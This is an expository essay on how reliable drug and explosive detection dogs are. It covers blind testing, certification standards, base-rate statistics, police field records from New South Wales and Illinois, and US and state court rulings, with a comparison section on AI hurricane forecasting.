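The experiment also doesn't show whether the dogs or their handlers made the mistakes. A handler may have prompted a dog to sit, or the dog may only have sniffed at something and the handler called it an alert. DeChant, Ford and Hall criticise the study in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (2020) for not observing the dogs' behaviour directly. Lit, a former detection dog handler, had also called for the experiment to be repeated with video. DeChant and colleagues also object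 that handlers at work usually don't know whether there is anything to find, whereas these handlers had been told that there was.

In their own experiment, the researchers filmed 20 professional teams and 39 sport detection teams. Each team searched three areas. The first two contained one target each, and the third had none. About half of the handlers knew that there were two targets and that one area was empty. The others knew neither.

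This knowledge made no detectable difference to false alerts in the empty area. Overall, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams gave a false alert there. Two of the eight sport handlers who had already found both targets and knew there were no more still called an alert. The knowledge did affect how the sport teams searched. Those without it spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area, and their dogs looked back at the handler about three times as often.

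These results are only weak evidence against handler cueing. Afterwards, the two groups of handlers reported that they had expected a target in the third area about equally strongly. If the instructions did not change what handlers believed, the experiment could not show the effect of belief. Each group also had only ten professional teams.

DeChant and colleagues then compared single-blind with double-blind searches and found similar accuracy in both. But their double-blind searches would not have met NIST's definition, because the judge knew where the target was, although she faced the wall. She was also a researcher who knew about unintentional cues, so she may have given fewer than an ordinary assessor would. Only 14 professional teams took part. If their true success rates in the two kinds of search had been 94% and 72%, about 13 teams would have been expected to succeed in one and 10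 in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

Those percentages come from a much larger comparison that did find a difference. Adele Quigley-McBride, Paola Prada-Tiedemann and Fred Helfers examined certification tests that 133 drug detection teams took between 2012 and 2017. Their abstract, reproduced in Behaviorist Book Club's *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing*, covers 667 first attempts. In vehicle searches, the pass rate was 94% under single-blind conditions and 72% under double-blind ones, compared with 100% and 88% in luggage searches.

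According to a radio report carried by LAist, Helfers, a veteran police dog handler, designed a double-blind test in which a roll of the dice decides which room or cars a team will search. Nobody in the room knows where the drugs are, and sometimes there are none. The dice have produced several empty searches in a row, and some new teams failed during one such run.

The lower pass rates may mean that assessors had been giving cues in the single-blind tests, or that many teams were not used to double-blind tests and were less confident in them. The researchers favour practice as a remedy, since many of the teams that failed a double-blind trial passed on a second attempt. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if every team had a 72% chance of passing a vehicle search each time, 72% of those that failed would pass the next time without having learned anything. Whatever the cause, the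 double-blind figure is the better guide to performance at work, where nobody can give the dog the answer.

### Rooms, cars and changes of handler

Performance also depends on where the dog is searching. Researchers working with the Polish police ran 1,219 test searches with 164 police dogs. Overall, 87.7% of the results were correct alerts, 5.3% were false alerts, and 7.0% were failures to find the drugs within ten minutes. The dogs gave correct alerts in 83.2% of searches in rooms, whether or not they knew the room, but in only 63.5% of searches around the outside of cars and 57.9% of searches inside them. A police force buying a dog for roadside searches would therefore expect too much if it relied on the overall figure.

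The three overall percentages add up to 100, which suggests that there were drugs to find in every search. If so, the 5.3% does not show how often the dogs would alert to a car without drugs, which is what a false alert rate usually measures. The researchers also found that the smell of drugs could linger for at least 48 hours. Some alerts in places without drugs may be accurate responses to a smell, though they are no more useful than false alerts to an officer looking for drugs.

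The Polish dogs gave more false alerts and searched more slowly in police examinations than in the last stage of training. Lazarowski and colleagues report that the researchers attributed this to the handlers' anxiety. Changing the handler can have a larger effect. In *You Are Not My Handler!*, Jamieson, Baxter and Murray (2018) tested nine dogs with two handlers each. The dogs' sensitivity was significantly lower with the second handler, and three dogs did not work for that person at all. A certificate a dog earned with one handler is therefore poor evidence of how it will perform with another.

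### A standard that no team met

American handlers can certify their dogs with many organisations, whose tests vary widely. In December 2022 a committee of specialists published a common standard for explosive detection dogs, ANSI/ASB Standard 092. To pass, a dog and handler must find at least 90% of the targets with a false alert rate below 10%. The test uses six explosives, which researchers refer to only by number for security reasons. Teams search rooms, vehicles, parcels and luggage, and take an odour recognition test in which the dog checks a line of small containers.

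The committee relied on expert opinion, and nobody had tested whether teams that met the standard would also do well at work. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, investigated this with a black-box study, which measures how often a judge is right on cases with known answers, without examining how the judge decides. Researchers had already used such studies to test fingerprint examiners and other human experts.

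Researchers tested 56 working teams of dogs and handlers from law enforcement, government and private companies at an office building, a university and a prison in different parts of the United States. Over two days, the teams carried out the searches in the standard and six more realistic scenarios. In one scenario, the dogs checked eight people carrying bags, and one of the targets was less than a gram of explosive in a pressure cooker. The handlers did not know where the explosives were. When a handler called an alert, an evaluator immediately said whether it was correct.

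None of the 54 teams that completed at least one full day would have passed. The best team came close, finding 88% of the explosives with a false alert rate of 6%. The standard searches included only 22 hidden explosives over the two days, so finding one more would have put it above 90%. Seven other teams found at least 70%, but 36 found half or fewer.

Karpinsky and colleagues suggest that the standard may be stricter than the tests the teams were used to. Some other certifications leave out the odour recognition test or use smaller search areas. Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) report a survey of handlers in *Insights from the field*. Of the explosive detection handlers who answered, 74% said that their dog had a national certification, but only 14% had certified a dog under Standard 092, and 44% had not heard of it. These percentages are rough because only 62 handlers completed the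 survey, and they were recruited through social media and professional associations.

Many teams also had little experience with the explosives. Four of the six are difficult or expensive to obtain, and some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year, when another agency hosts a certification. One handler told Sucher and colleagues that private teams are "never going to have access to that stuff". Detection rates for Explosive 2 were 87%, 74% and 64% at the three sites, and Explosive 6 had the lowest rate at every site.

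The false alerts suggest that some dogs had learned to detect the wrong things. Sharpie markers and anti-static bags caused the most. Trainers use the markers to label containers and the bags to store explosives, so a dog may have smelled both whenever it earned a reward. Lauryn DeGreeff, one of the researchers, told FIU News that repetitive training makes it easy for dogs to find "cheats" (*New study reveals gaps in bomb sniffing dog training resources*). One handler had a different explanation for an alert to a test container. The dog had never seen that type of container, and dogs may learn that anything unusual in a test is likely to bring a reward.

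Some results improved quickly with practice. At the first site, the researchers taped the parcels shut, which many handlers did not do in training. Only one of 20 teams found the parcel with Explosive 4 on the first day, compared with eight of 12 on the second, though the improvement may be partly due to which teams returned. At the second site, where the boxes had no tape, the number rose from seven of ten to all ten. At the third site, detection generally stayed level or got worse, and for Explosive 2 it fell from 92% to 35%.

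Bunker and colleagues later found that less than a day of training may help dogs search sealed parcels, though they could not rule out an effect of repeated practice. The same uncertainty applies here, because handlers who learn immediately whether each alert is correct are being trained as well as tested. The first day's results are probably the better guide to real searches, which often take place in unfamiliar buildings.

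Teams that did well on the standard generally did well in the realistic scenarios. The eight best averaged 79% on the standard and 86% in the scenarios. Most of the weaker teams did poorly on both, but two that found no more than half of the explosives in the standard searches found 100% and 80% in the scenarios. Karpinsky and colleagues conclude that results on the standard may predict how well a team works in practice.

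But five of the six scenarios contained explosives, which are rare in real searches. One handler told Sucher and colleagues about searching some 500 cars, none of which contained explosives. Long runs without a target may tire a dog or make its handler careless, and a two-day trial with explosives in most scenarios is a poor test of these effects.

The study was also single-blind. Both evaluators watching each search knew the locations, and Karpinsky and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators may have given them away without meaning to. Accidental cues would be more likely to raise scores than to lower them, so they do not explain why every team fell short. They might partly explain why the same teams did well on both the standard and the scenarios, if some handlers read the evaluators better than others did.

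Teams at the second site found the most explosives but also had the most false alerts, 13% on the standard compared with 6% at the first site. They may have been quicker to call an alert rather than better at telling explosives from other smells. That can be sensible in this work because, as one handler put it, "if you miss a bomb, that's it", while a false alarm wastes time.

### How much a clean record proves

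The best team's false alert rate of 6% is not directly comparable with the 40% of professional teams that gave false alerts in DeChant's empty area. Karpinsky and colleagues divided the number of false alerts by the number of harmless items they had put out, while DeChant and colleagues counted whole areas. If a dog has a 6% chance of alerting to each harmless parcel, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one false alert in a line of ten is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or 46%. For a dog at the standard's limit of 10%, it is 65%.

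Lazarowski and colleagues note that testers cannot calculate a true rate of false alerts when a dog searches a room freely, because the dog could alert in an unlimited number of places. Testers can instead report the share of alerts that are correct, but that share depends on how many targets they hid. Suppose the best team searched parcels, and one in a thousand contained explosives. With a sensitivity of 88% and a false alert rate of 6% per parcel, only about one alert in 70 would be correct. An alert would then justify inspecting the parcel more closely, but would hardly justify evacuating an airport.

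A perfect score can also mislead if the test is short. Suppose a dog searches 30 blank parcels and doesn't give a single false alert. If its true false alert rate were 10%, it would still have a 0.9³⁰ chance of doing this, which is about 4%. Statisticians usually take 5% as the cut-off for ruling out a possibility, so they look for the rate p at which a clean record over n trials would have exactly that chance:

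(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

If a dog gives no false alerts in n blank trials, the 95% upper limit on its false-alert rate is about 3/n. This is known as the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 30 blank trials without a false alert, the true rate could still be about 10%. Getting the limit down to 1% would take about 300. If the dog gives one false alert, it takes about 46 blank trials, rather than 30, to show that its rate is below 10%.

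Even a false alert rate well below 10% matters when targets are rare. Suppose that a dog finds 90% of targets and that 1% of parcels contain one. If its false alert rate is 5%, only about 15% of its alerts are correct. Yet a dog with that rate has about a 21% chance of getting through 30 blank trials without a mistake, so a clean record of that length does not reliably distinguish it from a dog that never gives false alerts.

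The rule also applies to missed targets, so a team that found all 22 explosives in the standard searches could still have a true miss rate of about 13%. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the searches the team will do at work. Thirty boxes searched in one hall on one morning share packaging, weather and assessor, so they predict performance on next month's cargo less reliably than 30 searches on different days in different buildings.

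## Field records of drug dogs and hurricane forecasts

Police logs of alerts and searches ought to be a better guide to a drug dog's work than controlled tests, because they cover ordinary handlers, real crowds and far more cases. One of the fullest sets of records comes from New South Wales, Australia. A law that took effect there in 2002 let police walk dogs past people in places such as railway stations, pubs and concerts. It also required the state's ombudsman, an independent official who examines complaints about public bodies, to review the law's first two years.

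The NSW Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006) covered two years, during which 17 dogs gave 10,211 alerts. Police searched almost everyone the dogs picked out and found drugs 26% of the time.

The rate has hardly changed since. According to SBS's *Fresh calls to end use of sniffer dogs at festivals after report*, police carried out more than 94,000 searches after a dog's alert between 2013 and the middle of 2023, and nearly 71,000 of them found no drugs, for a success rate of about 25%.

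### Two dogs with the same record

The 25% is a positive predictive value, which is what an officer needs to know when a dog alerts to someone. Unlike a test with planted drugs, the log reflects how many people in the crowd carry drugs, so the officer can compare the figure directly with the threshold for acting. The NSW Ombudsman, backed by a senior barrister's advice, thought 26% was too low for an alert alone to justify a search. Police now instruct officers to ask questions and observe the person's demeanour as well.

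But the figure doesn't show whether the dog has any skill. Suppose one dog flags 80% of the people who carry drugs and 5% of those who don't, in a crowd where 2% carry them. A second dog has no sense of smell and flags 6.5% of people at random, in a crowd where 25% carry drugs. Each dog passes 10,000 people.

| | Skilled dog, 2% carry drugs | Useless dog, 25% carry drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 650 | 650 |
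| Searches that find drugs | 160 | about 163 |
| Success rate | about 25% | 25% |
| Carriers the dog walks past | 40 | about 2,337 |

A police log would contain only the first three rows, which barely differ between the dogs. The fourth row would show at once which dog is useless, but police do not search people whom the dog ignores. This is one-sided feedback, in which people learn the results of only one kind of output. Norman would have the same problem if he had checked his newspaper only after hunches that the President was in New York.

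A 25% success rate doesn't measure how well a dog detects drugs unless we also know how many people in the crowd carry them. That rate means odds of 1 to 3, which equal the dog's likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds that a person in the crowd carries drugs. If 2% carry them, the likelihood ratio must be about 16. If 10% do, it is only 3, and if 25% do, it is 1, which means that an alert carries no information.

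Nobody knows which of these is closest for New South Wales, because police did not count the people the dogs screened, though observers from the ombudsman's office saw large numbers walk past without an alert. One scientist told the review that the rate was not much better than chance, because a national survey had found that 35.5% of people in their twenties had used illegal drugs in the previous year. But people are far more likely to have used drugs at some time in a year than to be carrying them on a particular afternoon, so this comparison sets the chance rate too high.

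A local police command made the opposite mistake. It called the dogs' success rate impressive compared with random breath tests, which catch a drunk driver about 3% of the time. That 3% is a share of all drivers tested, so the comparable figure for dogs would be a share of everyone they sniffed. That figure can't be calculated because the number of people sniffed is missing.

How often police find drugs after an alert clearly depends on the crowd. At the Big Day Out, a Sydney music festival, in January 2004, police found drugs on 59% of the 414 people they searched after an alert. That was more than twice the overall rate, although the dogs were presumably not twice as good at detecting drugs there.

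Success rates also differed between dogs, from 7% to 56%. The extremes come from fairly small samples, but one dog succeeded on 12% of 1,259 alerts and another on 45% of 589, a difference far too large to be luck. The NSW Ombudsman warned that some of the variation could reflect where each dog worked. A police force could still use the log to decide which dogs to retest, especially if it compared dogs that had worked the same stations.

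The dogs learned from one-sided feedback too. Police said handlers fed a dog on duty only once the person confirmed having drugs, but observers saw handlers feed their dogs after nearly every alert, often moving on before the search ended. A dog that gets food for sitting down, whether or not there are drugs, has little reason to become more selective. Handlers could also stay confident whatever the searches found. "My dog never lies," one told the review, and another thought anyone who denied contact with drugs after an alert was lying.

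### The smell that stays behind

Handlers reasonably reply that in the 74% of searches that found nothing, the dog may have smelled drugs that were no longer there. In Live Science's *Can Police Dogs Really Sniff Out Drugs?*, a New York State Police representative compared this residual odour to the chalk dust left after someone beats two blackboard erasers together. The Polish experiments support this explanation, since the smell lingered for at least 48 hours.

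New South Wales police put their dogs' accuracy at about 70%. They counted the 26% of searches that found drugs, plus the almost 60% of the remaining searches in which the person admitted some contact with drugs. Some of the admissions would hardly explain an alert. One person had a girlfriend who sometimes used drugs, and others had last taken drugs weeks, months or more than a year earlier. In a sample that the NSW Ombudsman checked, about a fifth of the admissions concerned other people smoking cannabis nearby, although the police said they knew of no scientific evidence that dogs respond to that.

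There is also no comparison figure for the 70%, because police did not question the people the dogs passed over. The national survey would have helped here. If a third of people in their twenties had used drugs within a year, many of those picked at random could truthfully have admitted some contact with drugs, and more could have mentioned a friend who smoked.

Searches can also miss drugs. One handler described a man whom officers had searched and cleared before the handler pulled apart the man's bread roll and found about ten grams inside. So some apparent false alerts were correct, though nobody can say how many.

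The distinction matters less to the person being searched than to the handler. The law allowed a search on suspicion that someone had drugs at that moment, and in the review's words, "It is not an offence to emit the scent of a drug." Parliament had also wanted the dogs to catch dealers, and their record on that was far worse, with 19 successful prosecutions for supply from 10,211 alerts.

How much a dog responds to residual odour depends partly on its training. A trainer told HuffPost that dogs can learn to ignore residue, but that most departments prefer dogs whose alerts give them legal cover for a search. The same article reports that, in one Illinois State Police dog unit's log from 2007 and 2008, officers found a measurable amount of drugs after about 26% of 136 alerts and no drugs after 28%. The unit's accuracy was therefore about 72% if traces count as a success and 26% if they don't.

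Missed drugs and residual odour are also why the US Supreme Court gave field records little weight in 2013.

### Searches with and without a dog

Comparing searches that followed an alert with searches that didn't might show whether the dogs help officers find drugs. Redfern Legal Centre's *The Use of Strip Searches & Drug Dogs in NSW* (2025) provides ten years of police data for this comparison, limited to strip searches. Officers found drugs in 2,713 of the 6,716 strip searches that followed a dog's alert, or 40%. Across all 82,471 strip searches, they found drugs in 11,136, or 13.5%. Subtracting the first group from the total leaves 75,755 searches that didn't follow an alert, and officers found drugs in 8,423 of those, or 11%.

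On these figures, a search after an alert was nearly four times as likely to succeed as a search without one. The centre, which campaigns against the practice, describes the other 60% of alerts as incorrect and does not calculate the 11% figure. At least at first sight, its data suggest that the dogs perform better than it concludes.

One of the comparison's two problems is how people were selected. Dogs often work at festivals, where more people carry drugs than on an ordinary street. Officers also choose whom to strip-search after an alert, perhaps based on how the person answers a question or what a pat-down reveals. Only about one in 14 searches prompted by dogs was a strip search, and the success rate across all these searches was 25%, compared with 40% for strip searches. The officers' choices may explain part of that difference.

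The 11% is also an unstable benchmark. The centre reports that police had set a target of 241,632 personal searches, including ordinary frisks, and came close to it in 2018–19. Officers with a target to meet may search people on weak grounds. NSW Parliament's *4984* (2026), a minister's answer to a written question, adds figures for two years in which strip searches were much rarer.

| Period | All strip searches | Found drugs, after a dog's alert | Found drugs, no dog |
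|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2023 | 82,471 | 40% | 11% |
| 2016 | 14,279 | 42% | 7% |
| 2023 | 4,456 | 67% | 17% |
| 2024 | 2,195 | 61% | 37% |
| 2025 | 1,989 | 62% | 33% |

In 2016, a search after a dog's alert was about six times as likely to find drugs as a search without a dog. By 2025, it was less than twice as likely. The ratio fell mostly because searches without dogs found drugs far more often once police were doing fewer of them. Searches after an alert still had a higher success rate in every year, which is some evidence that the dogs have skill, but the size of the difference depends largely on how careful the officers were.

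In a fair test, police at a single festival gate would search everyone the dog picked out and a random sample of those it ignored. The law does not allow this, because an officer needs a reasonable suspicion to detain and search someone, and being ignored by a dog is not grounds for suspicion. Researchers could ask for volunteers and promise not to prosecute, but people carrying drugs might not come forward.

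### Roadside searches in Illinois

The accuracy of a dog's alerts may also depend on whose car it sniffs. For the Chicago Tribune, Hinkel and Mahr (2011, *Tribune analysis*) examined three years of traffic stops by police in Chicago's suburbs. Officers found drugs or drug equipment after 44% of alerts, but after only 27% when the driver was Hispanic. Handlers gave the usual explanation of residual odour. That could explain a low overall rate, but it explains the gap only if Hispanic drivers' cars were more likely to smell of drugs that were no longer there.

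Handler cueing could explain the gap if officers expected to find drugs in those cars and signaled this to the dogs. Experts told Hinkel and Mahr that leading a dog around a car too many times can cause a false alert. But the figures could be the same even if the dogs responded the same way regardless of the driver. If officers called for dogs on weaker grounds when the driver was Hispanic, fewer of those cars would contain drugs and a larger share of the alerts would be false. For the share of correct alerts to fall from 44% to 27%, the odds that a car contained drugs would have to fall by about half. The records don't show whether the gap came from biased handling or a biased choice of cars, and an innocent driver could be searched in either case.

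For 2023, the Illinois Department of Transportation's *Illinois Traffic and Pedestrian Stop Study* shows a higher success rate and a similar gap. Officers found contraband in 58% of the cars they searched after a sniff. The rate was 61% for white drivers, 63% for Black drivers and 41% for Hispanic drivers. The dogs alerted less often to Hispanic drivers' cars (69% of sniffs) than to white drivers' (79%), so more frequent alerts do not explain the difference.

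Illinois also counts the sniffs, which New South Wales did not. Dogs sniffed 4,969 cars and alerted to 3,743 of them. Officers searched 3,598 of those and found nothing in 1,502. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *625 ILCS 5/11-212*, officers record whether a search followed a sniff only if the dog alerted, so the records don't show what was in the 1,226 cars that drew no alert. The lowest possible false alert rate comes from assuming that all of those cars were clean and that the 145 cars that drew an alert but no search all contained drugs. On those assumptions, 2,728 cars had no contraband and the dogs alerted to 1,502 of them, a false alert rate of 55%.

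Some of those 1,502 cars must have smelled of drugs, or held drugs that the officers missed. But judged by what officers found, the dogs were wrong about at least half of the empty cars, which the 58% success rate doesn't show. That rate looks respectable mainly because officers seem to have called for dogs when they were already suspicious. If officers had ignored the dogs and searched every sniffed car, they would have found contraband in at least 42% of them.

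### Forecasts that every storm tests

Hurricane forecasters get feedback on everything they predict. While a storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center issues a forecast every six hours of where it will be and how strong its winds will be, up to five days ahead. The forecast cannot alter the storm's path, and satellites and aircraft track the storm whether or not anyone expected trouble. Afterwards the centre reconstructs the path and measures how far off each forecast was. It scores forecasts that a storm will stay out at sea as well as warnings. The equivalent for a drug dog would be to search everyone it walks past.

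That makes it possible to judge a new, opaque model quickly. Conventional weather models use the equations of physics to calculate how the atmosphere will change. Google DeepMind's hurricane model instead learned patterns from decades of past weather and records of thousands of storms, and nobody can follow how it arrives at a particular track. The centre began using AI models in June 2025. In preliminary figures for that Atlantic season from Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, the DeepMind model's five-day track forecasts were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model.

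One season is a smaller sample than it seems, because the Atlantic had only 13 named storms in 2025 and successive forecasts of the same storm tend to be wrong together. Michael Lowry (2026), a hurricane specialist, reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that in the following season, up to September 6, the model had predicted storms' paths better than the centre's official forecasts, by as much as 30% at five days, and had roughly matched them on storm strength. AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day ones, and that the centre ranks it among its best tools.

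Forecasters still treat the model's output as evidence rather than simply publishing it. In October 2025, as Hurricane Melissa approached Jamaica, the centre's Philippe Papin noted in a public forecast discussion that about 40 of the model's 50 runs had the storm reaching Category 5, the strongest class. He forecast a Category 4, which already meant unusually rapid strengthening, and mentioned Category 5 as a possibility because the track was still uncertain. Melissa reached Category 5. One storm cannot show that he should have deferred to the model, but Lowry's comparison suggests that forecasters who adjust the model's five-day tracks make them worse on average. A complete record lets the centre check this by scoring every adjustment against the model's unadjusted forecast.

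Even a complete record covers only the storms that have happened. Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested how an AI model forecasts storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, and another on the same data with every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above removed, anywhere in the world. They then used each version to forecast Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

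The version trained without strong storms predicted much weaker storms than the ones that occurred. On the world's weather in general, it was about as accurate as the version trained on all the data. A user who compared their average scores would have had no reason to prefer either version, and would not have noticed the difference until a Category 5 storm arrived.

Sun and colleagues also removed strong storms from the training data one ocean region at a time. A version of FourCastNet trained without strong Atlantic storms could still forecast them with some skill, apparently because it had learned from similar storms in the Pacific. So a model may be able to forecast a storm that is new to its region but not one stronger than any in its training data. The DeepMind model's success with Melissa is consistent with this, because its training data included earlier Category 5 storms. DeepMind's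 model is different from FourCastNet, but Sun and colleagues expected their finding to apply to other models that learn in a similar way.

A physics-based model does not need past examples of storms of a given strength, because the same equations apply to all storms. These models also make errors on the most intense hurricanes, which are often too compact for a global model's grid to capture. But their errors have different causes, so forecasters have good reason to keep running them even after two seasons of less accurate forecasts.

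## Court challenges to dog evidence

The US Supreme Court's 2013 decision in *Florida v. Harris* is still the leading American ruling on when a dog's alert justifies a search. The case involved a dog handled by William Wheetley of the sheriff's office in Liberty County, Florida. Wheetley kept records only of the alerts that led to an arrest, whereas the US National Hurricane Center scores every forecast it issues. Because his records left out the dog's failures, even a dog with no sense of smell would have looked faultless in them.

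### Aldo's two alerts

On June 24, 2006, Wheetley pulled over Clayton Harris's truck because its licence plate had expired. According to the court's opinion on FindLaw, Harris was shaking and breathing fast, and there was an open can of beer in the cup holder. Harris refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley then walked Aldo around the outside. Aldo, a German shepherd trained to detect methamphetamine, marijuana, cocaine, heroin and ecstasy, alerted at the driver's door handle.

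Wheetley found none of those five drugs, but he did find 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches, a bottle of hydrochloric acid and a coffee filter full of iodine crystals, all ingredients for making methamphetamine. Harris admitted that he regularly made the drug at home. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again, this time for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but Wheetley found nothing of interest.

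Harris asked the trial court to exclude the evidence from the first search, arguing that the alert had not given Wheetley probable cause. His lawyer focused on Aldo's roadside work and certificate, and did not contest his training. The certificate, from a private company called Drug Beat, was valid for one year and had expired the year before the stop. Aldo had also earned it before he and Wheetley became partners in 2005. Wheetley gave the usual explanation for the two alerts, that Harris had probably left the smell of methamphetamine on the handle.

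The trial judge accepted the search, but the Florida Supreme Court rejected it. The court held that training and certification were not enough to show that the dog was reliable, and that the state must also produce the dog's field records, including alerts after which officers found nothing. Those records could show that a handler cues the dog or that the dog responds to lingering smells. The court said that an officer who had not kept them could never have good enough reason to think the dog reliable.

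The US Supreme Court reversed that decision unanimously. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that probable cause requires only a "fair probability" of finding contraband or evidence of a crime, judged on all the circumstances, and that the Florida court had turned this into a checklist. She questioned how a rookie dog could satisfy it. Unless the defence offers contrary evidence, a judge may presume that a dog's alert gives probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after a controlled test, or if the dog has recently passed a training programme that tested it. The Court found Aldo's training sufficient. Aldo had taken a 120-hour course with another handler and a 40-hour refresher with Wheetley, and the two trained together for four hours every week.

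### Whether controlled tests are the better measure

Kagan gave two reasons for distrusting field records, and the New South Wales figures illustrate both. Officers seldom learn what a dog has missed, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove that the dog was wrong. In a controlled test, by contrast, the people who hid the drugs know the right answers.

Specialists who work with dogs agree with her about fruitless searches. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Illicit Drugs* (2025), a draft from a body set up by the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, uses the term "non-productive response" for an alert that nobody can confirm. Such an alert may be an error or a reaction to residual odour, and according to the draft the two "cannot be distinguished in an operational environment".

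The legal test concerns what is in the car, but Kagan's argument is about how to measure the dog's reliability. No controlled test can show how likely it is that a car contains drugs when a dog alerts at the roadside, because that also depends on what share of the cars the dog sniffs contain drugs. A full field log, despite its faults, would have shown roughly how often searches after Aldo's alerts found anything.

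Kagan counted Aldo's response to residual odour on the door handle as correct, because a dog recognises an odour and not a drug. That is a fair way to assess Aldo, but it is little help in predicting what a search will find. Kagan answered in a footnote that a well-trained dog's alert still normally establishes a fair probability that a search will find evidence, but she gave no figures.

The tests in Aldo's case were also weak. Wheetley hid the drugs for the weekly exercises himself, so he presumably knew where they were and could have cued the dog. The training logs had two grades, and Aldo always received the higher one. The opinion records that Aldo found all the hidden drugs, but not how often he alerted to vehicles without drugs. At the Supreme Court, Harris's lawyers objected to the lack of blind testing. The justices refused to consider the objection because nobody had raised it at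 trial, so *Harris* does not settle whether a test without blinding is good enough. Blinding matters a good deal in practice, since drug dog teams have passed double-blind tests less often than single-blind ones.

The draft standard would improve on what Aldo went through. Certifying officials could not be people who routinely train the team, and a team would have to pass three kinds of search with no more than one miss or false alert in total. But the draft only recommends, using the word "should", that at least one part of the certification be double-blind, although it requires double-blind exercises in continuing training. The tests can also be short. One option is a line of nine containers, three of which would hold the compulsory drugs. A dog with a 10% chance of alerting to each of the other six would get past them without a mistake 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The draft also recommends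 using another certified dog to check the test area for stray drug odour, so the test of one dog would rely on another whose reasoning is also opaque.

Kagan also argued that police have their own reasons to want accurate dogs, since inaccurate ones waste time and put officers at risk. That is true of a department that wants to find drugs efficiently. But an officer who already wants to search a particular car has a different incentive, and the driver bears most of the burden of a fruitless search.

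The ruling lets the defence cross-examine the handler, call its own experts and ask about the dog's work in the field. The defence needs records to do this well, and a handler who never wrote down failed alerts has none to provide. The Florida checklist was rigid, but it gave police a reason to keep full records, and *Harris* removed that incentive. Most of the alerts that judges examine are also ones that led to an arrest, because people whom a dog wrongly picks out can sue, but few do. Harris could ask a court to exclude the pseudoephedrine from the first stop, but the second search produced no evidence to exclude.

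### Souter's fallible dog

Justice David Souter had raised the problem of mistaken dogs eight years earlier, in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005). A state trooper had stopped Roy Caballes for speeding and was writing him a warning when a second trooper walked a dog around the car. The dog alerted at the boot, where the troopers found marijuana. A majority of the Supreme Court held that the sniff was not a search in the constitutional sense. The majority reasoned that a sniff reveals only whether contraband is present, and that nobody has a legitimate interest in concealing it. Police therefore needed no suspicion of drugs before using the dog.

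Souter replied in dissent that this reasoning works only if dogs don't make mistakes. "The infallible dog, however, is a creature of legal fiction," he wrote. He listed cases in which courts had accepted dogs with poor records, including one that was right 71% of the time. Illinois had offered a study as proof that dogs are reliable, but Souter pointed out that dogs in the study gave false positives in 12.5% to 60% of tests, depending on the length of the search. When a dog is wrong, officers open a boot that contains only private belongings. Souter therefore wanted courts to treat the sniff as a search, which police would have to justify.

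Kagan could have accepted all of Souter's error rates, because a fair probability leaves room for many mistakes. But the two rulings together make alerts less reliable. *Caballes* lets officers take a dog around any car they have lawfully stopped, and *Harris* lets them search it if the dog alerts. When dogs sniff cars that police had no prior reason to suspect, a smaller proportion of those cars contain drugs, so a smaller share of alerts are right. If Souter had prevailed, police would have needed some reason to suspect drugs first, and alerts from the same dogs would have been more trustworthy. The court moved slightly in that direction in *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), which bars police from prolonging a traffic stop for a sniff without reasonable suspicion.

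The *Caballes* majority also assumed that a drug dog responds only to things that are illegal to possess. That stopped being true of cannabis in Colorado after voters legalised small amounts for adults in 2012. In *People v. McKnight* (2019), the state's supreme court considered a dog called Kilo, who had learned to detect cannabis and several other drugs and gave the same alert for all of them. His alert could now mean that a driver had a legal amount of cannabis. The court held that a sniff by such a dog is a search under Colorado's constitution, and that police need probable cause before they begin it.

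Even if courts ignore the constitutional point, legalising cannabis means that fewer of a dog's alerts lead to contraband. Suppose that a dog alerts to a hundred cars, of which 40 contain only a little cannabis, 20 contain other drugs and 40 contain nothing. Before legalisation, 60 of the alerts lead to contraband; afterwards, 20 do. The dog would still score just as well in a certification test. Police can avoid the problem with new dogs by leaving cannabis out of their training. The AAFS Standards Board's draft makes cannabis an optional odour, while cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine are compulsory.

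### Getting hold of the record

Idaho has given defendants more access to a dog's history than *Harris* required. In October 2021 police in Ada County stopped Shawna Pendleton because her car's registration had expired, and a dog called Edo alerted to the car. Officers found methamphetamine, marijuana and alprazolam, a sedative. Pendleton's lawyers asked for material on Edo's past performance, the trial judge ordered the state to produce it, and in 2023 the Idaho Supreme Court upheld the order.

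Pendleton then asked the judge to exclude the drugs, arguing that Edo was unreliable and that he had trespassed by touching her car with his nose. The Idaho Supreme Court had ruled in 2023, in *State v. Dorff*, that a drug dog's contact with a car could turn a sniff into an unlawful search, and the judge relied on that decision to exclude the evidence. *State of Idaho v. Shawna Rae Pendleton* (Bevan, 2026) reversed that order on October 14, 2026, and the case went back to the lower court. The judge had postponed the question of Edo's reliability until the trespass was settled, so no court had ruled on it five years after the stop and three years after Pendleton won the right to see his record.

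The sniff shows how much such a record could depend on the handler. Edo's final alert is a "head snap", a sharp turn of the head towards his handler, Officer Tad Miller. It is hard to tell whether a dog that looks at its handler is signalling or looking for a hint. The whole sniff took about ten seconds. Miller also interpreted Edo's huffing on the way to the car as a sign that he was following a drug odour, though the trial judge doubted that anyone could have picked out the moment when Edo traced the smell to the door. The AAFS Standards Board's draft defines an alert as a change in the dog's behaviour "as interpreted by the canine handler", so a log of alerts partly records the handler's interpretation.

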